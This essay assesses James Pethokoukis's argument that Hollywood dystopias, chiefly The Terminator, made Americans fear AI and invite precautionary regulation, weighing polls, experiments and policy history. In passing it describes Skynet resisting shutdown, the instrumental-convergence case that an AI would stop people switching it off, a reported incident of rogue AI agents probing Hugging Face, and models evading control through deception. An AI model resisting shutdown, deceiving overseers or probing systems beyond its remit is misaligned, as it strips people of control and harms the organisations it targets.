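# James Pethokoukis on science fiction, Hollywood dystopias and public fear of AI

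## Who Pethokoukis is and why science fiction matters to his account of progress

James Pethokoukis is an American writer on economic policy who thinks Hollywood has helped make his country afraid of the future, and of artificial intelligence in particular. In his view, dystopias (stories set in a bad imagined society or future) have crowded out nearly every other picture of what technology might bring. He argues that when a new machine arrives, people think of *The Terminator*, and frightened voters and officials then hold the machine back. He wants better economic policy and more science fiction about futures that people would like to live in. His argument rests on the historical claim that Americans were hopeful about technology until the early 1970s.

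Pethokoukis has worked since 2011 at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. Before that he was a business journalist at *Investor's Business Daily*, *US News & World Report* and the commentary arm of Reuters. He writes the newsletter *Faster, Please!* and published *The Conservative Futurist: How to Create the Sci-Fi World We Were Promised* in October 2023. He told Brink Lindsey (2024), in *How to create the sci-fi world we were promised, with James Pethokoukis*, that he began the book in the summer of 2020 as more of a lament. It grew more cheerful as Covid vaccines, SpaceX's rockets and ChatGPT came along. The conservatism of the title is mostly a defence of markets and individual rights. He also wants more immigration, denser cities and twice as much research spending, so his views differ considerably from those of the populist right.

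Pethokoukis mentions *The Terminator* (1984) more often than any other film in connection with AI. In the film and its sequels, the US military gives control of its nuclear weapons to Skynet, an AI system that attacks humanity when its operators try to shut it down. The survivors fight back, and Skynet sends a killer robot that looks like a man into the past to murder the mother of their future leader.

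### Up Wing, Down Wing and the Great Downshift

Pethokoukis took his main terms, *Up Wing* and *Down Wing*, from F. M. Esfandiary, a futurist who renamed himself FM-2030 and published *Up-Wingers: A Futurist Manifesto* in 1973. *Up Wing* means a "solution-oriented future optimism", the belief that technology and the growth it brings can solve big problems. *Down Wing*, the opposite outlook, "is about accepting limits, even yearning for them", according to a book passage quoted in The Daily Economy's review *Building the Future the Past Promised*. A Down Winger avoids the risks of innovation unless people already understand the possible harm.

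Pethokoukis finds Down Wingers on both the left and the right, among environmental groups and among conservatives who worry about what automation will do to a community. In a 2023 interview with the website Human Progress, he said a quick way to spot one is that the first thing they say about AI is that it will kill us, take our jobs, or both. This test may work well enough for sorting people by temperament, but it doesn't show whether a particular worry is right, because it would classify both a researcher with a careful argument about AI and a viewer who has just left the cinema as Down Wingers.

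Pethokoukis uses the term *Great Downshift* for the slowdown in US productivity growth and technological progress that he dates from 1973. In his book's introduction, which Hachette Book Group has posted as *An Excerpt of Conservative Futurist*, he writes that from 1948 to 1973 the economy grew by 4 percent a year and output per hour of work by 3 percent. Economists attribute part of the growth in output per hour to better-trained workers and more equipment. They call the rest total factor productivity and treat it as a rough measure of innovation. It made up two-thirds of the growth in output per hour, or about 2 percent a year.

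Over the next quarter century, according to a passage quoted by a reviewer for the Acton Institute, total factor productivity grew at only a fourth of its earlier rate, or about half a percent a year. Over twenty-five years, 2 percent annual growth raises what the same workers and machines can produce by 64 percent, compared with 13 percent at the slower rate. Growth recovered to 1.8 percent during the technology boom of 1995 to 2004, then returned to the slow pace. James Meigs's *The optimistic conservative's guide to the future* (2023), a Washington Examiner review of the book, reports Pethokoukis's estimate that on the old path the economy would be almost twice as large, with a median household income of $125,000 instead of $70,000.

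Pethokoukis starts his good years in 1955. Disneyland opened that year with its Tomorrowland, the polio vaccine arrived, and the space race was beginning. He also sees more hopeful science fiction from about then. He told Human Progress that the dates are somewhat arbitrary, and that he nearly ended the period in 1972, with the last Apollo flight, but chose the year when fast productivity growth stopped. He is impressed by how widely people shared the optimism of the time. Company heads and government officials expected much the same future as novelists did. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler worried that change would come too fast for people to bear.

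Several things then went wrong close together, and only some of them had to do with attitudes. Industry had already drawn most of the productivity gains it could from electrification and the combustion engine, and nothing as big took their place. New ideas became harder to find. After Apollo, Washington lost interest in paying for science on the same scale. (Total research spending is still about 3 percent of GDP, as it was during the space race, but a reviewer in The New Atlantis' *Accelerating to Where?* notes that the government's share has fallen considerably.)

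Regulation came next, after Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) and the Santa Barbara oil spill of 1969 drew attention to pollution. In 1970 Richard Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Meigs writes that these studies once took 10 pages and now generally run past 500. Meanwhile, Vietnam and Watergate wrecked public trust in the people who ran large institutions. Opponents of the war began to see the military, science and big business as parts of one "mega machine", a phrase Pethokoukis takes from the historian Lewis Mumford.

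The films got darker. *Soylent Green* and *Westworld* both came out in 1973. In the first, the people of an overcrowded New York unknowingly eat their dead, and in the second, the robots of a theme park kill the guests. *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* followed over the next quarter century.

### What culture is supposed to explain

Pethokoukis doesn't blame the slowdown on films, but he uses culture to help explain why it was "so sustained", which he told Lindsey was the deeper puzzle. Growth closes firms and changes jobs. He argues that people will put up with this if they believe it will make their own lives or their children's better, and that they need some picture of the better life to believe it. World's fairs used to supply one. Without such a picture, voters resist new technology and officials regulate it heavily, so growth stays low. People who have never lived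 through fast growth then find gloomy stories easy to believe. In *Future Schlock*, a 2022 newsletter, Pethokoukis wrote that Hollywood has "both reflected and encouraged" the gloom.

He still holds both parts of this view. In *Less ‘Dune,’ more ‘Foundation’* (October 2026), he argued that slow growth leads the public increasingly to see another person's gain as its own loss. A month later, in *Another Sequel to the “Blade Runny” Fallacy About Inequality and Technological Progress* (2026), he turned to the stories and quoted the futurist Herman Kahn, who thought in the 1970s that the most important step toward a better future might be to replace "the depressing images that now prevail".

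A loop of this sort could explain why a slump lasts, but so could other things. Lindsey, who agrees with most of the book, suggested in the same conversation that people in rich societies become cautious because they have a lot to lose. If that's right, they would have become cautious whatever films Hollywood made.

The journalist Ezra Klein also objected, on The Ezra Klein Show's *A Conservative Futurist and a Supply-Side Liberal Walk Into a Podcast …* (2024), that productivity had slowed across the rich world and that in fifty years no large country had overtaken the United States by avoiding its mistakes. Pethokoukis accepted that some causes, such as the rising cost of research, affected everyone, but said that American choices still mattered. He could perhaps count Hollywood among the shared causes, since it sells its films everywhere, although France built its nuclear plants despite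 having the same films.

The release dates of two films also count against the loop. *The Terminator* appeared in 1984, during the recovery that Pethokoukis remembers making him an optimist. *The Matrix* appeared in 1999, near the top of the only productivity boom since the Downshift. If slow growth makes films more pessimistic, fast growth should make them more optimistic, but it didn't in these two cases. He could reply that a decade of good news is too short to change a culture. That may be true, but then the economic half of the loop, growth's effect on films, looks weak.

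### Was science fiction ever cheerful?

In the Human Progress interview, Pethokoukis said that it used to be "hard to find negative science fiction". Taken literally, this is wrong. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers rise up and wipe out the human race. Alexander (2026), in *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined*, still uses the play as a guide to the humanoid robots now entering production. In Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927), the workers of a future city live underground and run its machines for the rich above, until a robot in the shape of a woman incites them to riot.

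Eight years before *The Conservative Futurist* came out, the critic Tasha Robinson (2015) argued in *No matter what Tomorrowland says, the future has always looked bleak* that filmmakers have been "embracing catastrophe all along". She was responding to the Disney film *Tomorrowland*, whose villain complains that people used to love the future and now consume its collapse as entertainment. In the comedy *Just Imagine* (1930), a future state gives people numbers instead of names. The 1950s, which nostalgic Americans tend to remember as untroubled, produced *Godzilla*, *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* and *Them!*, which features giant radioactive ants. *Tarantula*, about a laboratory experiment that gets loose and grows, came out in 1955, the year Pethokoukis picks for the start of the good times.

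Robinson's examples are selective, and she allows exceptions, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*. She also groups together films as different as *Them!* and *Soylent Green*. *Them!* is set in the America of 1954, not the future, and scientists work out how to kill the attacking ants. In *Soylent Green*, the disaster happened long ago and nobody is going to put it right. Calling both films "dark" would obscure the difference that matters to Pethokoukis's complaint.

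A count of science fiction films and television shows by decade does show the difference. For The Pudding's *who killed the world?* (2024), a journalist took the 200 titles with the most votes on the film site IMDb from each decade since the 1950s and had ChatGPT 4o answer questions about each plot. Stories from the 1950s are mostly set in the viewer's own time. Something threatens the world, and the heroes use science to understand and defeat it. In more recent stories, the heroes still face threats and usually leave the world better than they found it, but the stories much more often begin in a near future that people have already ruined, with great inequality and suffering.

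This supports a weaker version of Pethokoukis's claim, about the balance between hopeful and ruined futures. It doesn't support a sudden break in 1973, because The Pudding describes a slow change over several generations. The method also has weaknesses. Today's voters decide which films represent the 1950s, and 200 titles probably cover most of that decade's output but only a small, popular share of the 2010s'. The journalist checked samples of the answers by hand but concedes that some of the judgments are subjective. Because the count begins in the 1950s, it can't show whether those years were normal or unusually optimistic after the era of *Metropolis*.

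Critics who work from memory rather than counts tend to see a turn at about the right time. *Where is the dream?*, in The Space Review, places it just after *2001* (1968), when filmmakers left spaceflight for stories such as *The Omega Man* (1971), set on a wasted Earth. A contributor to Cambridge University Press's Cambridge Blog says American speculation about the future grew more dire through the 1970s, both in science fiction and outside it. Robinson herself describes the films of that decade as grim and paranoid. So the weaker claim, that a shift in proportions was visible by the early 1970s and went on for decades, seems to me to survive.

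But a shift that early is hard to attribute to a bad economy. *Soylent Green* reached cinemas in the spring of 1973, before anyone could have known that productivity growth was about to collapse, and it was based on Harry Harrison's 1966 novel *Make Room! Make Room!*. Novelists were writing dystopias throughout the boom, including Ray Bradbury, whose *Fahrenheit 451* dates from 1953. Lyndon Johnson expressed unease too, in a 1964 speech that Klein played for Pethokoukis, warning of polluted air and water, overcrowded parks and "an ugly America". People had begun to dislike what growth was doing to their surroundings while growth was still fast.

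People can also easily overrate how much the public of the 1960s wanted hopeful science fiction. Virginia Postrel, in *Stop with the "Jetsons" Nostalgia!*, a friendly reply to Pethokoukis, points out that *Star Trek*, the most famous hopeful show of those optimistic years, had "lousy ratings" when it first aired. It became a success through reruns in the gloomy 1970s, when Pethokoukis found it as a boy near Chicago.

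A hopeful period is even harder to find for AI. Pethokoukis counts *2001* as an optimistic film, yet the ship's computer kills most of the crew. Adam Thierer, a technology policy scholar who shares his dislike of dystopias, told him in the *Future Schlock* interview that it has always bothered him that writers celebrate the spaceship and then make the AI on board the villain. People also feared real machines in the years Pethokoukis considers optimistic. In November 2026, Pethokoukis (2026), in *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out*, compared present fears about automation with a scare in the middle of those years, about two decades before Skynet first appeared on screen. Unemployment was low then too.

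## Do films make people afraid of AI?

Pethokoukis has said for at least three years that films shape how people see AI. In his 2023 interview with Human Progress, he asked whether it should be any surprise that "the go to example for AI is the Terminator". He said he couldn't blame people, because they had so few positive images to set against it. A few months later, he told Lindsey that the *Terminator* films had become the "cultural touchstone" for a technology that could solve a lot of problems. He said every news story about AI seemed to come with a passing reference to the films or a picture of a killer robot.

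In October 2026, Pethokoukis wrote that Americans' view of AI "seems informed less by Data" than by the "genocidal Skynet", the AI in the *Terminator* films. Data, an android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, is a gentle and loyal officer who would like to be more human. Pethokoukis then cited a *Politico* poll from September in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI could one day destroy humanity.

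He is broadly right about the news, although "every story" is an exaggeration. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained in 2018 that journalists insisted on illustrating every article about the subject with a picture of the Terminator. The habit has lasted, and in September 2026 the public broadcaster NPR ran *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, a segment by Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026) on the long history of killer AI in cinema.

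The claimed shortage of friendly machines is less convincing. Data first appeared in 1987, three years after *The Terminator*, and stayed on television for seven seasons. R2-D2, the helpful robot in *Star Wars*, is older than both. Many people who think of Skynet when they hear about AI must have seen friendly machines too. Perhaps the frightening ones are easier to remember, or Skynet fits a worry people already had.

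### What the polls measure

The London firm Public First ran the *Politico* poll online from 13 to 15 September 2026, surveying 2,064 American adults. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent moderate. Pethokoukis's 63 percent is the sum of these three groups, and about two in five of the people in it called the risk moderate.

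Other wordings produce very different numbers. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival, but someone can be concerned about a disaster they think very unlikely because it would be so bad. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, added that Americans were "much more worried about AI being used by people" to harm others, which is a different threat from the one in *The Terminator*, where the AI itself attacks humanity.

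None of these figures shows where the fear came from. The *Politico* result would be the same whether all 63 percent got their fear from a film, an interview with the head of an AI company, or using a chatbot at work. Pollsters could ask people directly, but people often don't know why they believe something.

The closest thing to an answer comes from Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, which reports how voters described AI in their own words. Ten percent said they were afraid of AI or called it dangerous, 5 percent mentioned threats to jobs, and 1 percent mentioned fears out of science fiction. The 1 percent figure probably understates Hollywood's influence, because a film can influence people who never mention it. Still, if Skynet were the first example most voters thought of, more of them would presumably have mentioned it.

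### Experiments and surveys of viewers

Two political scientists, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, tested whether science fiction changes people's attitudes to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using Hollywood to scare the public. In Good Authority, Young and Carpenter describe asking a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half the sample answered before giving their views on the weapons, so that the films were fresh in their minds, and the other half answered afterwards.

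Neither reminding people of the films nor calling the weapons "killer robots" made a significant difference across the whole sample. When respondents explained their opposition, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or practical reasons for not letting a machine decide whom to kill. Carpenter had earlier reached the same conclusion about the label, and argued that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

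Giving people a reason to have these weapons can change their opinions, even though a frightening name did not. Michael Horowitz, replying to Carpenter on the blog Duck of Minerva (2016), cited his own research, in which support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary.

Young and Carpenter did find one result that supports Pethokoukis. People who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more, and reminding them of the films strengthened their opposition. This happened only among the most devoted viewers. That pattern fits some of Pethokoukis's own examples of fiction's power, such as Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk, who were also fans and who both say *Star Trek* inspired them to start rocket companies.

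Young and Carpenter reminded people of films but didn't show them any. Almost every American adult already knows roughly what the Terminator is, and the experiment had no comparison group of people who had never heard of it. The result could therefore mean that the films have little effect on the public, or that they affected nearly everyone years ago and a reminder adds nothing.

The finding about devoted viewers is also hard to interpret, because people choose what they watch. Suppose, for example, 120 of 200 heavy viewers of science fiction are afraid of AI, compared with 80 of 200 light viewers. The films may have frightened the extra 40 people, or people who were already afraid may enjoy films about their fears.

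The films may also have had no effect. Suppose that 70 percent of people who follow technology news are afraid of AI, compared with 30 percent of everyone else, whatever they watch. If 150 of the 200 heavy viewers follow the news, 105 of them are afraid, along with 15 of the other 50, for a total of 120. If only 50 of the 200 light viewers follow it, 35 of them are afraid, along with 45 of the other 150, for a total of 80. The difference in how many follow the news would be enough to produce the same gap.

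Surveys give some reason to take this possibility seriously, because people with more experience of AI often worry more. In one YouGov survey, 63 percent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. In a late 2024 survey reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, 36 percent of all adults were concerned about this, compared with 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. The pattern isn't universal. When YouGov asked about technology in general ending the human race, people who had worked in the technology industry were about as concerned as everyone else, at 43 percent against 41. But the people who know and use AI most are not the calmest, as they should be if the public's fear came mainly from films filling a gap in its knowledge.

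Americans who watch a lot of science fiction also tend to be more favourable than others to AI, gene editing and even the idea of copying a human mind into a computer. A story may make an invention exciting even when it ends badly. Psychologists have tested the effect of a whole film by showing some people a film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a film without one. Those who saw the robot had a clearer idea afterwards of what such machines are, and people with a clearer idea tended to be more open to them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if films simply made people afraid, though a single film can't reproduce the effect of decades of films about killer robots.

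Films probably influence how enthusiasts think about particular technologies, sometimes for the better, but the evidence that they have made the wider public afraid of AI is weak.

In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner suggests that people mention *The Terminator* so often because of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging something by whichever examples come most easily to mind. There are almost no historical examples of a new technology threatening to end the world, so both experts and ordinary people draw on fiction.

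Drezner mentions the rapper Snoop Dogg's reaction in 2023, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology. Snoop Dogg had heard that the "old dude that created AI" thought it wasn't safe, and he wondered whether we were all in a movie. He made the comparison with a film after hearing the scientist's warning. The films may often work like this, giving people a way to picture a worry they got elsewhere.

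### Why concern rose when it did

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share saying "more concerned" was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022, rose to 52 percent in 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. The latest round, in June 2026, surveyed 3,488 adults, according to the polling firm SSRS (2026).

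Nearly all of the rise therefore came within about a year. *The Terminator* was 38 years old when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it can't by itself explain a sudden jump.

Pethokoukis could answer that the films had prepared people to see ChatGPT as the beginning of Skynet. Hollywood also kept making films about dangerous AI. *M3GAN*, about a murderous robot doll, and a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI villain both reached American cinemas in 2023. This theory is better than one about old films alone, but it implies that the films would not have caused the fear without the new technology or the news about it.

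The influence of films also doesn't easily explain the differences between groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61 percent among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44 percent. Both groups grew up with the same *Terminator* films. Politics seems a more likely cause, since Donald Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and his supporters may have followed him, but the figures don't prove this.

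Age is a less clear test. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that 55 percent of adults under 30 are now more concerned than excited, up 24 points from 2021. They were all born after the first two *Terminator* films came out, though they can stream them. According to Pew Research Center, concern among people 30 and over rose mainly in the first two years, while concern among younger adults is still rising.

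Worry about work may explain part of that. TechSpot (2026) reports that 71 percent of Americans in the same Pew survey expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64 percent two years earlier. Pew's main question is about AI in daily life, so someone who fears for entry-level jobs can answer "more concerned" without having thought about extinction. But worry about work can't explain everything, since 72 percent of respondents in the late 2024 survey reported by MarketingProfs weren't concerned about losing their own job or having their hours cut. Fear of losing a job is also very different from fear of human extinction. Pethokoukis combines the two when he jokes that AI will destroy humanity "presumably after it takes all our jobs".

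Warnings from people in the industry are a more direct explanation for the fear of extinction. In March 2023, well-known Silicon Valley figures signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and Hinton left Google later that spring. The *Politico* poll similarly came after Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for slower development. According to The Express Tribune, about half of the respondents thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction were sincere, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also followed a week of public warnings.

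The timing fits, but the warnings came alongside much more capable AI, and polls can't easily separate their effects. The warnings of early 2023 also don't seem to have frightened more people as the year went on. In April, YouGov (2023) found that 46 percent of 20,810 adults were concerned about AI ending the human race. In November, YouGov found that 43 percent were.

Reported incidents may have added to the worry. The Express Tribune's page with the *Politico* results linked to a report that rogue OpenAI agents had probed the AI company Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before a major hack. That could alarm a reader who has never seen *The Terminator*. But the polls don't show how many people had heard of such incidents, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

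Polls also suggest that many Americans already have positive expectations of AI, whatever Hollywood shows them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans are optimistic about what AI will do for science but worried about jobs, and that they want to slow its development without stopping it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a similar mixture of optimism and worry.

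### Whether the fear is right

Even if Pethokoukis were right that most people got their fear of AI from films, the fear could still be correct. *Jaws* left many people with a view of sharks that didn't match the science, but *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* were about a real danger, since asteroids do hit the Earth. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous writer skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that these two films got people thinking about asteroids after a comet hit Jupiter, and that this coincided with lasting bipartisan support for efforts to prepare for them. Finding out whether a fear spread by a film is justified requires studying the danger itself.

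Some people who worry about AI think *The Terminator* gets the main point right. The journalist Matthew Yglesias makes this case in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He argues that the risk from AI lies in the mostly offscreen part of the story, when the military hands its defences to a system that nobody fully understands, rather than in the android with the shotgun. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet responds to an attempt to shut it down by firing missiles at Russia, because it knows that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home. Yglesias also likes the third film, in which blowing up the laboratory has only delayed Skynet, because competing armies will go on building such systems.

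skluug reduces the real concern to two statements. People may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Time travel aside, these are also the premises of the film.

Several people who take the risk seriously dislike the comparison to science fiction. The journalist Kelsey Piper said that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk with ridiculous stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity". The podcaster Sam Harris called spontaneously malicious machines a "cartoon fear". In their view, an AI wouldn't need to hate anyone to be dangerous. Almost any goal would give it a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it couldn't reach the goal once it was off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate steps.

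skluug replies that this is exactly what happens in *The Terminator*. Skynet "saw all people as a threat", in the words of the first film, and in the second it fights back when people try to turn it off. Neither explanation mentions hatred. skluug thinks the critics may have been remembering *The Matrix*, in which a machine makes an angry speech comparing humanity to a plague.

skluug is right about the script. But a film's effect depends on what people remember, and Yglesias admits that most people who saw these films once, twenty years ago, remember Arnold Schwarzenegger getting into fights. Piper and Harris are well informed about AI, and if they associate the film with hatred, plenty of other viewers probably do too. The film also makes the war look winnable. skluug concedes that humans and machines fight on fairly even terms in the film because otherwise there would be no story, and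 that a conflict with a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at most intellectual tasks) could be much worse. Other researchers expect people to gradually come to depend on AI systems that then fail them, which would be less like a war.

None of this makes the film evidence that AI is dangerous. skluug goes too far in writing that people tell stories about AI turning on humanity because it might really do so. Writers also need villains, and they invented the giant ants of *Them!* when there was no prospect of real ones. But Pethokoukis can't dismiss the fear by pointing to Skynet either. When someone worries that a powerful AI might resist being shut down, the useful reply is about how such systems behave and whether people can control them, neither of which depends on James Cameron's film.

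## Does fear drawn from fiction shape AI policy?

Pethokoukis cares about public fear of AI mainly because he thinks it leads governments to regulate the technology before anyone knows what harm it will do. "Tech progress delayed is tech progress denied," he wrote in his 2023 *New York Post* article "Biden threatens to stifle US tech innovation."

That could be true whatever made people afraid. Hollywood shares the blame only if a story changed what a government did. But people also use stories in political arguments to name things they already wanted, and a law can resemble a novel its drafters never had in mind.

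### Guilty until proven innocent

An American company can usually sell a new product without asking permission, and can be sued if the product hurts somebody. Under the precautionary principle, the government instead holds a new technology back until its makers show it is safe. Adam Thierer, the policy scholar who complained to Pethokoukis about villainous ship's computers, says this treats inventions as "guilty until proven innocent".

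Pethokoukis and Thierer both think that precaution leads regulators to neglect the harm of holding back something useful. That harm is nearly invisible, since nobody can name the patients whom a delayed drug would have saved, while everyone can see the victims when regulators let through something dangerous.

Pethokoukis's main precedent is nuclear power. Thierer uses it too, drawing on *Where Is My Flying Car?* by the scientist J. Storrs Hall. An industry's costs normally fall as it gains experience, but Hall writes that in nuclear power and some other fields "regulation clobbered the learning curve". Public attitudes turned about fifty years ago, careers in nuclear physics lost their appeal, and "major discoveries stopped coming". Thierer adds that the precautions hurt the environment as well as human welfare.

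This is a good warning about the harm delay can do, but it is weak evidence about the influence of films. The obvious film to blame is *The China Syndrome*, about a cover-up at an unsafe reactor, but American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before it opened in March 1979, because demand for electricity had slowed and building costs had soared. People also had real accidents to fear, at Three Mile Island twelve days after the film opened and at Chernobyl seven years later.

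### Thierer's version

Thierer made a fuller case that fiction leads to bad AI policy in a July 2022 essay for the magazine *Discourse*. He and Pethokoukis discussed it that September, and the text is in Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022). He argues that dystopian stories prepare the public to accept heavy regulation based on "hypothetical worst-case scenarios". AI is especially exposed to this because writers depicted it before it reached the market. Thierer quotes the business professor John Jordan, who says no other technology has been "so widely described and explored before its commercial introduction".

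Pethokoukis also thinks apocalyptic stories draw attention away from duller problems, such as how to make drones and driverless cars safer. He adds that they may push talented people out of building AI and into restricting it, much as Hall thinks happened with nuclear power.

Most of this is prediction. Thierer writes that policy could slow progress if this mindset shapes it. His one example of precautionary rules already in force is the European Union's, which he mentions in passing and doesn't attribute to fiction.

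Thierer also assumed that the fears were baseless. He wrote that "the vast majority" of experts considered claims about superintelligence "wildly overplayed", and he quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying fears of runaway AI weren't "even remotely well grounded". OpenAI released ChatGPT four months later. By September 2026, employees of leading AI companies were publicly supporting a ban on superintelligence, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). One of them, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also wanted more government oversight than Donald Trump did. These people could be wrong, but Thierer's appeal to expert opinion is no longer convincing.

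Thierer wrote that if there were "a kernel of truth" in the stories, governments should adopt some of the extreme measures suggested by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, such as worldwide surveillance of AI researchers. He meant this to show how absurd the fears were. Someone who now thinks the stories do contain a kernel of truth needn't want worldwide surveillance, but they can't get much reassurance from the essay either, because its argument largely depends on the stories containing none.

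### Two presidents and their films

Pethokoukis opened his October 2026 newsletter with the possibility that a film gave Ronald Reagan the idea for missile defense. In *Murder in the Air* (1940), Reagan played a secret agent in a plot about a ray weapon that could bring down enemy aircraft. In 1983, as president, he proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles. "I really want to believe this is true," Pethokoukis writes of the connection, but he claims only that the story might be true.

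Even a proven link would fit Pethokoukis's argument poorly, because the film would have made a president enthusiastic about an untested technology rather than frightened him into banning one. Fiction did supply a nickname for the plan, which Democrats called "Star Wars" to mock it. Pethokoukis has better evidence in a 1987 speech to the United Nations, in which Reagan said that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced "an alien threat". But Reagan was using aliens to illustrate a point about cooperation, and the remark led to no policy.

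The story about Joe Biden fits the argument better, because it involves both AI and fear. In October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required leading developers to share their safety test results with the government. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Biden signing new AI order*, that he had spent part of a weekend at Camp David watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, an aide who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Taylor Millard went further in an opinion piece, calling the order perhaps the only one "ever inspired by Tom Cruise".

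Biden was already concerned about AI before the film reached American cinemas in July 2023. In June he told a meeting of civil society advocates in San Francisco that the subject was important and that they should take as long as they needed. His cabinet discussed AI at two meetings, and his science advisers discussed it at two more. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from a three-second sample.

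Boak and O'Brien connect those experiences to particular parts of the order. The fakes led Biden to prioritise labelling AI-generated content, and he wanted to protect older people from callers who used cloned voices to impersonate relatives. He also thought the government had acted too late on social media. Neither the reporters nor Reed connect the film to any provision.

The harms listed at the start of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) include fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and risks to national security. A later definition covers models that could evade human control through deception, which is closer to the film's Entity, but researchers had been warning about that for years. The film may have made Biden worry more, but it probably didn't add anything to the order.

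Trump revoked the order in January 2025, when about half of Americans told pollsters they were more concerned than excited about AI. The election of a president who disliked the order mattered more than the public's fear.

### *Dune* and the superintelligence bill

In the same newsletter, Pethokoukis accuses "AI doomers" of taking their ideas from *Dune*, Frank Herbert's series of novels, begun in 1965. He would rather they read Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Long before the first *Dune* novel begins, humanity rose up in the Butlerian Jihad, destroyed its thinking machines and adopted a commandment: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

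The machines in *Dune*'s revolt, the Butlerian Jihad, have little in common with Skynet. Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* explains that people had come to rely on machines so heavily that the technocrats who controlled them ruled everyone else. The rebels feared these technocrats more than the machines. The idea also predates Hollywood. Plough's *Maniacal Visions* traces the revolt's name to Samuel Butler, who published *Erewhon* in 1872, two decades before the first cinemas opened. The satire contains a long discussion of what machines might become.

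*Dune* clearly influenced the journalist Michael Cuenco, who published an essay called "We Must Declare Jihad Against A.I." in the magazine *Compact* in 2023. Like the people in Herbert's novel, Cuenco wanted to prevent human-level AI, and he thought policymakers should make this "an explicit objective". But the reason Pethokoukis quotes is an economic one, Cuenco's hope for a "class truce" that would unite everyone who stood to lose from AI against those who stood to profit.

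Elon Musk read the same books and in 2014 praised Herbert for advocating limits on machine intelligence, but he later started an AI company. Ed Finn, who directs the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, finds the industry full of such readers. In *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he mentions that Sam Altman of OpenAI invoked *Her*, a film about a man's romance with an AI, when introducing a new version of ChatGPT. If people who like the same kind of fiction can either want to ban AI or decide to build it, we can't predict much about the policy they will support from what they have read.

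Pethokoukis then remarks, half joking, that *Dune*'s prohibition "has now found its way into legislation in Washington". He means the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would permanently ban any system that outperforms people at most mental tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

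The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans in advance and get final approval before releasing anything to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill is a clear example of the precautionary principle that Pethokoukis and Thierer discuss.

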